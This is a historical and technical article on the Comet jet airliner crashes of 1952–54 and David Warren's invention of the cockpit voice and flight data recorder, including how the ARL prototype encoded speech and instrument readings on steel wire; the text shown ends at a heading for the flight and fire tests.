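# The Comet losses, the invention of flight recorders, and what an equivalent would be for AI systems

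## The Comet losses and the evidence investigators lacked, 1952–1954

A flight recorder is a device that an aircraft carries so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. A flight data recorder (FDR) stores instrument readings such as height, speed and heading, and a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Both are crash-survivable, meaning the stored record withstands impact, fire and water. Journalists call either device, or the pair, the "black box", and researchers who want robots and AI systems to keep a comparable record have borrowed the name and the idea.

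The Comet, the British aircraft whose losses prompted the proposal for a voice recorder, carried neither device. The de Havilland Aircraft Company began designing it in September 1946 and flew the first prototype in July 1949. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, opened its Comet service on 2 May 1952 with an aircraft registered G-ALYP. This was the world's first jet to carry passengers on a schedule, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). To make jet engines economical, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice the height of other airliners at the time. The cabin was therefore pressurized to as much as 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside air, about 50 percent more than usual, and it was pressurized and depressurized on every flight.

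### Accidents on the ground and at take-off

Seven Comets crashed between 1952 and 1954, killing 110 people, according to the National Museum of Australia. The count includes a taxiing accident at Calcutta in July 1953, for which the Aviation Safety Network lists no deaths among the 42 people aboard.

*The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001), a history thesis at the University of Melbourne, describes two other Comet accidents, both during take-off. At Rome in October 1952, a BOAC pilot raised the nose too early, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway without getting airborne. Nobody died, and the captain was at first blamed. In March 1953, another Comet hit a bridge during take-off and burned, killing everyone aboard. Later analysis of both accidents pointed to the take-off technique. De Havilland's test pilot, John Cunningham, developed a new one, in which the pilot keeps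 the nose wheel on the runway until the aircraft reaches a set speed, then raises the nose to climb.

The other 99 deaths came in three aircraft that broke up in the air, and there the investigators had much less to go on.

### Calcutta, 2 May 1953

Exactly a year after the first scheduled service, the Comet G-ALYV left Calcutta for Delhi and climbed into a thunderstorm. Radio contact ended six minutes after take-off, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. People on the ground saw a burning aircraft come down through the rain. All 43 people on board died. BOAC described the crew's last known message as a routine report that the aircraft was climbing on track, in a statement printed in The Times of India's *Delhi-Bound B.O.A.C. with 42 Persons Aboard Missing*.

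An Indian court of inquiry reported within four weeks. It concluded that the airframe had failed in the squall, either because severe gusts overstressed it or because the pilot overcontrolled the aircraft or lost control of it. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary, the court found no sign in the wreckage of sabotage, lightning damage, bad workmanship, defective material or engine failure. It could not determine whether the gusts or the pilot caused the failure, because there was no evidence of what the crew did with the controls.

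This wreckage had fallen on land. India sent a large part of it to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the British government's aeronautical laboratory at Farnborough, where engineers laid the pieces out on a hangar floor in their original positions. The RAE's *Press Visit to R.A.E* (1954), a set of notes for visiting journalists, describes the method. The engineers mapped where each part had fallen and deduced the order in which the parts had come off. They then checked that order against scratches, dents, paint marks, blistered paint and smoke stains. One side of the tailplane had come off first, then the other, then one wing and then the other. Fire had followed the break-up, and the engineers dismissed lightning and explosion as causes.

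They could not tell from the order of failure what had caused it. Either something had put the aircraft into a very abnormal condition of flight, or it had met weather that would have broken any aeroplane. The notes also described the accident as having "probably nothing to do with fatigue", the weakening of metal under repeated loads. That judgement has never been officially overturned for Calcutta. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the British inquiry of 1954, saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian court.

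Farnborough already had instruments that kept a record in flight. Its counting accelerometer counted gusts by severity, and engineers had used it to survey the British air routes. A newer "fatigue meter" would log the bumps a single aircraft met over its life. Engineers wanted these figures to estimate how long a wing would last, but a lifetime tally of bumps is of little help in working out what happened in the last minute of one flight.

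### Elba, 10 January 1954

G-ALYP, the aircraft that had opened the service, left Rome for London at 0931 GMT with 35 people aboard. At 0950 the crew reported passing the Orbetello radio beacon. The captain of another BOAC aircraft, G-ALHJ, then heard the words "George How Jig from George Yoke Peter did you get my", and nothing more. These were the two aircraft's call signs, GHJ and GYP, in the spelling alphabet of the time. The captain thought the transmission had stopped, rather than that another aircraft had talked over it. He put the time at about 0951, when G-ALYP was probably approaching 27,000 feet.

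The interrupted message gave investigators a time and strongly suggested that the accident was sudden, but it gave no information about the instruments, the controls or anything the crew had noticed. The time was also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Four witnesses on Elba put the crash into the sea at about 1000, nine minutes after the message, but the RAE later estimated that the burning centre section took about three minutes to come down. The witnesses' times may have been imprecise.

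Boats from Elba recovered 15 bodies. Pathologists from Pisa found injuries from explosive decompression (a sudden loss of cabin pressure) and from impact against parts of the aircraft, as well as burns that came after death. This was good evidence that the cabin had opened before the fire reached anyone, but it did not show why the cabin had opened.

Most of the aircraft lay in about 130 to 180 metres of water. The Royal Navy searched with underwater television, which nobody had used for this purpose before, and first found wreckage on the seabed on 12 February. By the end of August the searchers had raised about 70 per cent of the aircraft's empty weight. Very little of that had arrived when BOAC and the government had to decide whether the Comets could fly again.

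### The open explanations and the return to service

BOAC had suspended Comet passenger flights on hearing of the loss. A committee under Charles Abell, its deputy operations director for engineering, then looked for anything that could have caused the accident. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which handled the airworthiness of British civil aircraft for the minister, also sat on it. When Abell reported on 17 February, Farnborough had received only floating wreckage. Several explanations were still open:

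- Weather had an obvious claim at Calcutta. Off Elba conditions were good, with at most some clear-air turbulence near a jet stream.
- Fire was the committee's favourite. Witnesses had seen part of G-ALYP fall in flames, and the engines sat inside the wings.
- A fuel explosion was conceivable, because kerosene, the new jet fuel, ignites under different temperatures and pressures from petrol. Fuel had also escaped from a vent in G-ALYP's left wing during refuelling at Karachi and again at Beirut on the same journey.
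- Sabotage had left no trace at Calcutta, but with most of G-ALYP on the sea bed nobody could yet exclude it there.
- Loss of control could have come from the hydraulic units that moved the control surfaces, or from flutter, a dangerous vibration of those surfaces.
- Structural failure might have begun in the wing, where cracks had just appeared in a prototype on test at Farnborough, or at a faulty window panel. The committee had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, because de Havilland had put a test section through 18,000 pressurisations.

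The engineers had no means of choosing among these, so they tried to guard against all of them. Sear counts more than sixty modifications, including different fuel pipes and new fire and smoke detectors. Workers also fitted steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose, although no engine of the type had ever lost one. The only recommendation aimed at fatigue concerned the wing. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote to the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

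The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, conceded in March that nobody had found a cause that satisfactorily explained the Elba crash, and that the Calcutta crash might conceivably have had the same cause. It still recommended a return to normal service, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954. G-ALYP's engines had reached de Havilland's engine company only two days earlier, and examination there showed that none had failed before the aircraft broke up.

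### Naples, 8 April 1954

Sixteen days later G-ALYY, on charter to South African Airways, disappeared between Rome and Cairo with 21 people aboard. The crew reported at about 1857 GMT that they were abeam Naples and climbing to 35,000 feet. At 1905 Cairo received a routine signal with their departure and expected arrival times. No further signals came, and the inquiry placed the accident at about 1910.

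Investigators had less evidence than for either earlier loss. Searchers recovered six bodies, some seats and a little other floating wreckage. The rest had sunk in roughly 1,000 metres of water, where salvage was hopeless. Sear records no witnesses. While the aircraft waited about 24 hours at Rome for a part, engineers found loose bolts in the left wing, left there after a careless inspection in London. They refitted them, and the inquiry was satisfied that the lapse played no part in the loss. The inquiry also spent a good deal of time on who had guarded the aircraft overnight. For some of the period it was an Italian finance guard whose main job was to stop smuggling. Lord Cohen thought it unlikely that an intruder had got aboard.

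Investigators did know that the two losses were similar. Lord Cohen wrote that the aircraft had failed at about the same height and after about the same time in the air. The match was fairly rough by his own figures, since the aircraft lost off Elba sent its last message 20 minutes after take-off, at around 27,000 feet, while G-ALYY had been flying for 38 minutes and was near 35,000 feet. Still, both had been climbing out of Rome in harmless weather, and the winter's modifications had made many of the other explanations less likely. BOAC stopped all Comet services again, and within days the minister withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness.

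### The finding of metal fatigue

The RAE put a complete Comet, G-ALYU, in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 actual flights it had made. G-ALYP had made 1,290 flights and G-ALYY 900 when they were lost, within the spread that engineers expect among nominally identical structures. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof where the first fracture had occurred, beside a window for a radio aerial, and it showed fatigue at a bolt hole. Lord Cohen's report of February 1955 attributed the Elba accident to failure of the pressure cabin through metal fatigue, a finding the investigators reached without any recording of the flight.

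The investigators relied on the tank test, the salvaged metal, the bodies, and wooden models that they released from a balloon to see how the pieces would fall. Their case for fatigue rested partly on eliminating other causes. Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, was not entirely satisfied that two cabins would both have failed so early, but he agreed that fatigue was the most probable cause if one was confident that everything else had been excluded. There was no wreckage from the Naples crash with which to rule out other causes, and Lord Cohen gave no positive answer for that loss, calling fatigue "at least possible".

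His recommendations covered stress measurement, fatigue tests on whole cabins and research into pressure cabins, but not flight recorders. According to Hansard (1955), the minister told Parliament that the Comet I could not return to airline use without extensive and costly modification.

### The question in Melbourne

Australia had an interest in the Comet because airlines expected it to cut the journey from Europe from three days to one. The Department of Civil Aviation (DCA), then Australia's aviation regulator, called a meeting of experts in Melbourne to discuss what might be causing the crashes. The Aeronautical Research Laboratories (ARL), a federal government establishment founded in 1939 that supported the air force and the aircraft industry, hosted the meeting. ARL's staff knew a great deal about metal fatigue and had tested 222 Mustang fighter wings.

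Sear dates the meeting to 1953, soon after the Calcutta crash, but the National Museum of Australia links it to the 1954 investigation. The minutes are lost. The surviving account comes from David Warren, an ARL fuel chemist who attended in case a fuel tank had exploded, and who described the day to Sear almost fifty years later. He remembered fifty or sixty people, each with a possible explanation. According to Sear, one suggestion was that flying higher and faster might burst the pressure cabin at its weakest point, like a balloon.

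Hindsight may have sharpened that memory. If it is accurate, and if Sear's date is right, somebody in the room described what would happen to G-ALYP months in advance, and the others had no way of knowing which suggestion was correct. Warren also remembered someone raising the possibility of a hijack, and someone asking how anyone would ever know, with everybody on board dead. He was still thinking about that when he had the idea of a recorder in the cockpit.

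## Earlier flight recorders and David Warren's proposal of 1954

Test engineers were recording flights almost twenty years before the Melbourne meeting. In early test flying, the only record of an aircraft's performance was often handwritten notes made in the air. As aircraft became faster and more complicated, engineers needed many precise readings taken at the same instant, so they built automatic recorders. Feltham (1981) traced the accident recorder back to these test instruments in a doctoral thesis, *A Systems Approach Towards Developing Design Requirements For Accident Data Recorder Survival*.

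### Recorders on film and metal foil

In 1939 François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin tested a photographic recorder at the flight test centre at Marignane, in the south of France. A thin ray of light inside the recorder fell on a mirror that tilted according to a reading such as height or speed. The reflected ray landed on a moving strip of film 8 metres long and 88 millimetres wide. As the reading changed, the spot of light moved sideways across the film, so the developed film showed a curve that an engineer could read without a playback machine. French test centres were still using the design in the 1970s.

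Other engineers photographed the instruments. American officials began work on this in 1936. They had trouble lighting the cockpit at night without disturbing the pilot's vision, and tried very dark red filters and infrared film. British engineers used "auto-observers", in which a camera photographed a duplicate set of instruments. Feltham thought these adequate for testing some of the larger aircraft of the Second World War, but too bulky and too limited in capacity for later work.

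Scratch recorders cut lines into metal foil, so they needed no light. A mechanism drew a roll of foil past several styli at a known rate, and each stylus moved with one instrument. A line's position across the foil gave the reading, and the distance along the foil gave the time. Some accounts credit Len Harrison and Vic Husband with a wartime version at Farnborough that used copper foil and was meant to survive a crash and a fire, but there is little documentation for it.

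Film and foil both suited test flights better than accident investigation. A test crew knows roughly when to record and normally brings the record back. Investigators of an airline crash need a recorder that was running on that one flight out of thousands, and a record that is still readable after the impact and fire.

Photographic recorders were particularly vulnerable in a crash. Feltham wrote that engineers discovered this as soon as they tried to turn flight-test recorders into accident recorders. The light-sensitive paper tore easily and could not stand even moderate heat. It also had to stay in the dark, so a split casing could ruin the record. Foil was somewhat tougher. Manufacturers chose aluminium because a stylus could easily mark it, but aluminium melts at about 640°C and tends to distort or tear. A crash could also drive the styli into the soft metal and damage the traces. Manufacturers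 later introduced steel foil, which melts at about 1,430°C.

Film and scratched foil were also single-use. Even the versions that airliners eventually carried needed a new roll every 50 to 125 hours for photographic paper, or every 200 to 500 hours for foil. Changing rolls is a small chore in a programme of test flights, but an airline would have to do it across its whole fleet for records it would almost never need.

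Warren made a further objection in October 1955, after the magazine *Aviation Week* described a new photographic recorder. He told his superior that a still camera, which takes pictures at intervals, would probably miss the critical moment. Warren had a rival design to promote, and his objection does not apply to Hussenot's continuous trace. But even with unlimited film, all these devices would have recorded only what the instruments showed, not what the crew said.

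### How much of the invention was Warren's

The official Australian account, the Defence Science and Technology Group's *David Warren*, credits Warren with inventing "the world's first flight recorder", and the National Portrait Gallery's *Dr David Warren* uses the same phrase. École Polytechnique, the French engineering school where François Hussenot studied, credits Hussenot instead in *François Hussenot, Inventor of the flight recorder*. Hussenot died in a test-flight crash in 1951, three years before Warren's proposal. Fayer (2006), in *A Villacoublay, il y a 70 ans*, dates the first photographic recorder carried aboard an aircraft earlier still, to about 1936 at the French test centre at Villacoublay.

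The Australian claim is wrong for instrument recorders. Besides the French devices, the Finnish engineer Veijo Hietala built a recorder in 1942 for fighter test flights. In the United States, James J. Ryan applied for a patent on a flight recorder in August 1953, eight months before Warren's memorandum.

American regulators had already ordered airliners to carry recorders twice in the 1940s, and had withdrawn the order both times. A French requirement of December 1948 led some operators to install recorders voluntarily. The National Museum of Australia therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that commercial planes did not use data recorders at the time of the Comet crashes.

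It is less clear whether Warren was the first to propose recording speech. In August 1943 the US Army Air Forces put a magnetic wire recorder aboard a B-17 bomber on a mission over occupied France and recorded the crew's intercom conversation, which was broadcast on American radio two days later. By 1944 aviation writers were imagining such recorders on commercial aircraft to help investigators.

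Warren has a good claim to the first worked-out proposal for a cockpit voice recorder intended to explain accidents. Sear considers it clear that the 1954 proposal was the first and reports no dispute that the design was Warren's. Sear is not entirely impartial, since his grandfather was one of the engineers who later developed the ARL recorder, but he criticizes the legend of the lone Australian genius. The 1954 proposal was for a voice recorder only. Warren suggested adding instrument readings in November 1955, and the combined device that most people mean by "black box" dates from then.

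### The Minifon and the hijack question

Warren's recollection is the only surviving account of the Melbourne meeting, and so of how he got his idea. He told Sear that the discussion went on for hours, much of it about specialised problems outside his field, and that his mind wandered to a gadget he had seen at a trade exhibition. This was the Minifon, a German pocket recorder that stored two hours of sound on magnetic wire. Its makers meant it for businessmen dictating letters, but it was good enough for music. Warren, a swing enthusiast, had been thinking that he could record Benny Goodman from the front row with a Minifon if Goodman came to Australia, and make copies for his friends.

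When the possibility of a hijack came up, Warren thought of the Minifon. He imagined a passenger dictating into one when a man stood up with a hand grenade. If investigators could find the wire, they would hear the threat, the struggle and the explosion. He then imagined the recorder in the cockpit, where it would capture anything the crew said, whether about a hijacker, a control that was giving trouble or an engine that had stopped.

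Parts of this story are probably later additions. Warren said the hijacker wanted to go to Cuba, which became the usual destination for hijackers in the 1960s but would have been an odd choice in 1953. The date of the meeting seems more reliable. Warren set the imagined hijack over India, which fits the Calcutta crash, and the meeting must have taken place some months before April 1954 to leave time for the events he described next.

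At the tea break Warren told a colleague that aeroplanes should carry miniature recorders. The colleague said it might be a good idea but this was the wrong moment, because the meeting had to decide what had happened and there had been no recorder in the wreckage. Warren later thought this quite wise. He sent a note to his superintendent, Bruce Kennedy, asking whether he should patent the idea, write a report, build a recorder, or put the idea in the waste-paper basket. Kennedy told him that he was a fuel chemist and should leave it to the instruments group. After finishing his work on fuel tanks, Warren asked the group about its progress and found that its staff had forgotten the idea.

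In early 1954 Warren got a new supervisor, Tom Keeble, who suggested that he write a formal technical memorandum to see whether anyone was interested in his idea. Warren did so quickly.

### The memorandum of April 1954

The memorandum, "A Device for Assisting Investigation into Aircraft Accidents", is dated April 1954, the month of the Naples crash, though Museums Victoria dates the memorandum to May. Sear reproduces its main passages, which form a short argument in several steps.

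Warren first divided accidents by whether the crew had any warning. Structural failure, abnormal weather, errors of judgement and overcontrolling by the pilot would all give at least a slight warning, but the crew could not know about a sudden event such as the explosion of a fuel tank or a saboteur's bomb. An investigator who knew which group an accident belonged to could already rule out many theories.

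The rest of Warren's proposal depends on his assumption that in almost all accidents the pilot gets some advance sign, from what he sees, the feel of the controls, an automatic alarm or an instrument. The pilot would then usually complain or shout to the co-pilot. Unless the crew were already talking on the radio, there would often be no time to tell the ground, so the words would be lost with the aircraft. The passages in Sear contain no count of past accidents to support this assumption.

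The device was a closed loop of steel wire that ran continuously past two magnetic heads. The first head erased the wire. The second recorded sound from the cockpit by turning the microphone's signal into a varying magnetic field, which left a pattern in the steel. A full circuit took about two minutes, so the wire held only the last two minutes of conversation. Fraser (2023), an engineer who joined the ARL project in 1961, notes in *Black Box* that the loop removed the need to keep replacing the wire.

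Warren specified that the loop would stop automatically when an accident happened. If it kept running, it would erase the evidence within two minutes.

He then went through what investigators might hear:

- In a fire, they would almost certainly hear a shout from whoever noticed it first, followed by instructions.
- Where a pilot was handling the aircraft carelessly, as people often suspected in take-off and landing accidents, the co-pilot would probably criticise him or warn him.
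- If a fuel tank exploded, normal conversation would break off with the start of the explosion and then silence.

Warren expected the recorder to be much smaller, lighter and cheaper than an ordinary wire recorder, because it had to hold only two minutes of sound and needed neither high sound quality nor a way to play the wire back in the aircraft. It could start automatically with the engines, so the crew would not have to remember to switch it on. He wanted it in all major aircraft, and especially in types at an early stage of development, a description that fit the Comet in 1954.

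He also expected crews to object to being recorded all day. His answer was that the recorder would keep running while the aircraft taxied in after an uneventful flight, and its loop would record over everything said in the air. This works only if the loop is short. If investigators later wanted an hour of conversation instead of two minutes, the recorder would still hold part of the flight when the engines stopped, and crews would have reason to object again.

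It is unclear whether Warren's 1954 proposal included protection against impact and fire. *The Black Box* (Warren and Fraser, 1998) describes this protection as part of the idea from the beginning. Fraser's later summary of the proposal lists only the voice recording and the short, self-erasing wire.

### Whether a recorder would have solved the Comet case

According to Museums Victoria, Warren was convinced that a recorder could have revealed why the Comets crashed. He and Fraser explained in 1998 that the technical committees could not trace the cause, but that there was a good chance the crew had known it and talked about it while they dealt with the emergency.

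A cockpit recording would almost certainly not have explained the loss of the Comet off Elba. The crew's interrupted call to another aircraft was routine. A growing fatigue crack does not move an instrument needle or change how the aircraft handles, and the pilots would have had no reason to hear it, so they would have had nothing to discuss. Once the crack is long enough for the remaining metal to give way, the rest of the fracture takes a fraction of a second. At best, the recording would have held normal conversation, a bang and silence. It would not have shown where on the fuselage the fracture began, and the engineers needed to find a bolt hole beside one particular window.

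A recording would still have helped investigators exclude some causes. If the crew had said nothing unusual in their last two minutes, investigators could have more or less ruled out violent weather, a struggle with the controls, or a fire that the crew had noticed. Fire was the BOAC committee's favourite theory. A sabotage bomb, a fuel explosion and a burst cabin would all have remained possible.

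Warren's memorandum put structural failure among the accidents that come with a warning, and gave fuel-tank explosions and bombs as examples of accidents that come without one. An investigator who relied on this division and heard no warning on a recording from the Elba crash would have wrongly concluded that the structure was probably sound.

Warren expected the start of an explosion to register on the wire, but the recording might not have been enough to establish the cause of a crash. He had not asked for high-fidelity sound. John Bibo, then technical services manager at the airline Ansett, sat on the council that considered the proposal in 1955. He told Sear that a device based on the Minifon could not have picked up the other audio clues that modern recorders capture along with voices. Investigators of later sudden break-ups had better recordings and still found the last fraction of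 a second hard to interpret.

The recorder would also have had to stop when the aircraft broke up. The burning centre section of the Elba aircraft fell for about three minutes, so a two-minute loop that ran until impact would have erased the recording of the break-up. Loss of electrical power might have stopped the recorder, but only if it had no supply of its own.

Investigators would also have had to find the recorder. The Navy located the Elba wreckage only five days before the BOAC committee reported, so a recorder in it would probably have been recovered too late to influence the committee. It might have been recovered in time to affect the decision to resume flights in March. A recorder in the Naples aircraft would have stayed on the seabed with the wreckage. Fraser notes that even the later ARL project included no work on underwater locator beacons.

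The memorandum's reasoning applies much better to two of the other Comet accidents. Warren expected the co-pilot to say something in accidents like the take-off crash of March 1953, though investigators identified the problem with the take-off technique without a recording.

The case for a recorder is stronger at Calcutta, where searchers could have reached it within days. Recorded remarks about the turbulence, or a warning from the first officer, might have helped the Indian court decide whether the gusts or the pilot's handling caused the crash.

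Speech alone would not have shown how far the pilot moved the control column. In 1958, American rules began to require recordings of airspeed, altitude, vertical acceleration, heading and time. These would not have shown it either, because they describe how the aircraft moved, and a gust and a hard pull on the controls can both produce a sharp vertical acceleration. Together, though, the voices and these readings would have given the court far more evidence than it had.

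The most valuable recording from Calcutta might have been one of the crew talking normally until the sound stopped. It would have given the court a reason to look for causes other than the storm, eight months before the crash off Elba.

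## How the Australian prototype worked, 1957–1962

ARL called its recorder the Flight Memory. In its final form it had two boxes in the aircraft and a third unit on the ground. Cockpit microphones and sensors for the instruments fed an electronics unit, which combined their outputs into one electrical signal. The signal went to a fireproof box in the tail, where a recording head wrote it as a magnetic pattern on a very thin steel wire. After an accident, engineers would take the wire to the ground station, which separated the speech from the instrument readings.

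Warren had none of this when he began his trials, only a Minifon dictation machine. His supervisor, Tom Keeble, had obtained it by telling the public service that it was office stationery.

### Microphones and engine noise

Younger staff at the DCA let Warren sit in the cockpit during routine test flights. In his first recordings, the engines drowned out the pilots. He realised he needed directional microphones and filters, and got help from the audio laboratory of the Postmaster-General's Department, which ran Australia's telephones.

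Sear quotes one of the solutions from a patent application that Warren drafted in 1958. Warren drilled several sound holes and connected each one by a tube to the capsule, the part of a microphone that turns sound into an electrical signal. He chose the tube lengths so that every route from the pilot's mouth to the capsule was equally long. The pilot's voice therefore arrived through all the tubes in step, and the waves reinforced each other. Noise from another direction travelled a different distance by each route, so it arrived out of step and partly cancelled itself.

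How well this works depends on the pitch of the noise. Sound at 1,000 Hz has a wavelength of about 34 centimetres, so two routes that differ in length by 17 centimetres cancel it. An engine drone at 100 Hz has a wavelength of 3.4 metres, so tubes short enough to fit in a cockpit do little to cancel it. A filter can remove the drone instead, since people can understand speech without its lowest frequencies.

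Warren tested microphones on two airliners, the turboprop Vickers Viscount and the piston-engined Douglas DC-6B. According to Fraser's *Black Box*, he reported in 1958 that the speech was easy to understand, provided he chose and placed the microphones well and used noise cancellation.

### Mirfield's wire recorder

An ordinary Minifon recorded for two hours and then had to be rewound by hand. Warren wanted a machine that could run indefinitely unattended. He took sketches to Theon "Tych" Mirfield, a freelance instrument maker in Melbourne, who asked for £1,000. Keeble could spend only £600 without asking head office, which he expected to refuse. Mirfield was annoyed but accepted £600 when Warren promised him that his name would appear on the device and on the next report about it. ARL also supplied two Minifons worth £200 each.

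The plan was for one Minifon to record while the other rewound, and then they would swap. Hours of wire have to be wound on reels, and a reel cannot record while it is rewinding. Warren's 1954 proposal did not have this problem because it used a two-minute closed loop of wire, which needed no rewinding.

The arrangement also accounts for the four hours of memory that Fraser gives for the finished machine. If each wire holds two hours, the first has already rewound when the second is full, and it starts recording over its oldest material. Half an hour later, the first wire holds the newest half hour and the last hour and a half of its previous recording, and the second wire holds the two hours in between. The pair always contains exactly the last four hours. Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* describes the store as a continuous loop, which is how it behaved, although the wire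 was on reels.

The wire was 0.05 millimetres in diameter, about as thick as a fine human hair. According to an ARL press release of December 1961, which Sear reproduces, a complete four-hour record weighed three ounces, or 85 grams. If all of that weight was steel, the wire was about 5.5 kilometres long and passed the recording head at about 38 centimetres a second.

Mirfield's machine is usually called the Mk 1, following Fraser. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder* dates it to 1957 and Fraser to 1958. Sear says it was ready for demonstration at the end of 1957, which fits either date. He also says the team tested it on a DCA aircraft that September, but it would not have been finished by then, so that flight may have been one of the microphone trials. Fraser writes that Warren claimed a successful flight test in 1958, but that there is little documentation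 of the results. The evidence that the Mk 1 worked in the air is therefore fairly weak.

### Why Warren chose wire

Warren chose wire over magnetic tape, the obvious alternative by the late 1950s, because wire could withstand much higher temperatures. Tape is plastic with a magnetic coating, and fire easily damages it. Wire also stored more in a given volume than the tape of the time, so the fireproof box could be smaller. The wire still needed a box because iron loses its magnetism at about 770°C, well below its melting point.

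Using wire instead of tape made the rest of the design harder. Tape is wide enough for several tracks side by side, but a wire has only one, so speech from all the microphones and readings from all the instruments had to share it.

The other difficulty was keeping the wire at a constant speed. In a tape recorder, a rotating spindle called a capstan pulls the tape past the head at a constant rate. A wire recorder has no capstan, so the turning reel pulls the wire directly, and the wire's speed depends on how thickly it has built up on the reel. The layers did not necessarily build up the same way during playback as during recording, so a note could play back at a higher or lower pitch than the one recorded. This hardly matters for speech, but it is a serious problem if the note represents an altitude.

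### Putting speech and instrument readings on one track

Warren solved the problem of the shared track with an idea from the Morse code he had learned as a schoolboy. He could record the readings as a series of dots at a pitch outside the range of the voice, a technique called frequency multiplexing. In the 1962 machine the data tone was at 3,500 Hz, slightly above the highest frequency that telephones of the period carried. On playback, one filter passed the speech and another passed the tone.

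The eight instruments also had to share the tone. A switch connected each in turn, a technique called time multiplexing, so the wire held a burst of tone for the altitude, then one for the speed, and so on through all eight before the cycle repeated.

The engineers still had to make each burst represent a number, and they tried three methods:

- **Loudness.** In the Mk 1 a loud beep meant a high reading and a soft beep a low one. Anything that weakened the signal on the wire therefore looked like a change in the instrument. Sear gives the uncertainty as about 5 percent.
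- **Pitch.** EMI, the British electronics company that held the UK licence for the Minifon, worked on the recorder for about six months in 1959 and let the pitch of the note carry the reading. Changes in loudness no longer mattered, but changes in the speed of the wire did, and this method was not accurate enough either.
- **Counting.** Lane Sear, an engineer at ARL and the grandfather of the historian, kept the pitch fixed and let the reading determine how long the burst lasted. The ground station then counted the cycles in it. The uncertainty fell to about 1 percent.

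Counting cycles works because a change in wire speed changes a burst's length and pitch by the same factor, in opposite directions. For example, a reading of 100 cycles at 3,500 Hz takes 28.6 milliseconds. If the wire runs 5 percent too fast on playback, the burst lasts only 27.2 milliseconds, but its pitch rises to 3,675 Hz, so it still contains 100 cycles. Warren and Fraser call this "pseudo-digital" in *The Black Box* because the ground station recovered a whole number although the wire carried an ordinary tone.

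The 1 percent figure is about what one would expect. At 24 readings a second, each burst lasts at most a twenty-fourth of a second, enough for 146 cycles at 3,500 Hz. Miscounting by one cycle therefore gives an error of about 0.7 percent of the full range, or somewhat more if the engineers left gaps between bursts.

If the percentages refer to the full range of an instrument, altitudes recorded from an altimeter that reads up to 40,000 feet would have been uncertain by about 2,000 feet in the Mk 1 and 400 feet in the 1962 machine. With an uncertainty of 400 feet, an investigator could have followed a climb or a dive but could not have told whether an aircraft approaching a runway was 300 feet too low.

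### How often the recorder read each instrument

Sources disagree about the sampling rate of the Mk 1. Warren and Fraser's 1998 account gives eight readings a second, while Fraser's later *Black Box* and Sear both give four. Four is the better figure, and eight is probably a confusion with the number of instruments. The four readings must be the total for all eight instruments, because four from each would make 32 a second, and Warren and Fraser describe the later rate of 24 as an increase.

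The Mk 1 took four readings a second across eight instruments, so it read each instrument once every two seconds. An airliner flying at 200 metres a second travels 400 metres in that time. The 1962 Mk 2 took 24 readings a second, three from each instrument, so the same airliner would travel about 67 metres between altitude readings.

| | Mk 1 (1957–58) | Mk 2 (1962) |
|---|---|---|
| What carried the reading | Loudness of a tone | Number of cycles of a 3,500 Hz tone |
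| Uncertainty | About 5% | About 1% |
| Readings a second, all instruments | 4 | 24 |
| Readings a second, each of eight instruments | 0.5 | 3 |
| Distance flown between readings at 200 m/s | 400 m | 67 m |

According to the 1961 press release, the unit could record "any desired number of instruments" at 24 readings a second. This was true, but 24 was the total for all the instruments. With 24 instruments, the unit would have recorded each one once a second, and the aircraft would have flown 200 metres between readings of the same instrument.

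Three readings a second are enough to record a stall, a gradual loss of height or a badly flown approach, but in a sudden break-up like the Comet's, everything of interest might happen between two readings. The speech track was continuous, so it would have recorded the last fraction of a second better.

### The 1962 machine and its makers

In August 1960 ARL decided to build a complete airborne prototype itself. The DCA lent aircraft but provided no money. Warren was a chemist and needed electronics engineers, so the laboratory's instruments group provided Lane Sear, Walter Boswell and Ken Fraser, who was 24 at the time of the flight test.

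Warren later told Jeremy Sear that Lane Sear did the conceptual work on the encoder, Boswell built it, and Fraser designed the playback system. Fraser remembers that he and Lane Sear contributed about equally to the circuits on the aircraft and on the ground, and that Boswell did the assembly. In both accounts, Warren supplied the idea and the requirements rather than the electronics. Mirfield, who also made the updated wire deck, has a strong claim to more credit than he usually gets. He designed the part that had to survive a crash, and the British firm Davall later adapted his design for its "Red Egg" recorder.

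The engineers put the new electronics in a separate box. The electronics were not needed once the signal was on the wire, so only the deck had to be in the fireproof container in the tail.

The recorder also had to keep running if the aircraft lost electrical power. Fraser's *Power Supply for the A.R.L. Flight Memory Airborne Equipment* describes a supply that normally drew on the aircraft's 28 volts and switched briefly to its own battery pack if that failed. The motor that drove the wire deck ran in step with its alternating current, so an inverter supplied that current at a stable 400 cycles a second to keep the motor's speed constant. The wire's speed still varied with the thickness of wire on the reels.

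A battery could have kept the two-minute loop of 1954 recording long enough after a break-up to erase the sound of it. A four-hour memory could run until the battery was flat without losing anything important. But the battery could not help if the aircraft broke apart ahead of the tail, because that would cut the recorder off from the cockpit microphones.

Because the Mk 2 had a longer memory, Warren could no longer promise that taxiing in would erase the crew's conversation. After a flight of less than four hours, the recorder still held all of it.

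### Playing the wire back

The ground station separated the two frequency bands and counted the cycles in each burst of tone. *Development of Digital and Analogue Systems of Decoding Pulse Width Modulated Data* (Fraser, 1968) describes the decoder, which worked with some commercial equipment and could draw each instrument's readings as a curve on a paper chart. For the best accuracy, engineers connected an external electronic counter, and they could add a digital printer to produce a permanent list of numbers.

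Warren wrote the crew's words next to the curves on one of the charts from the test flight, so an investigator could see what the aircraft was doing when somebody spoke. Neither a voice recorder nor a data recorder can show this alone, and two separate recorders can do so only if their clocks agree. The ARL device recorded speech and readings on the same stretch of steel wire, so they could not drift out of sync.

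### The flight test and the fire test

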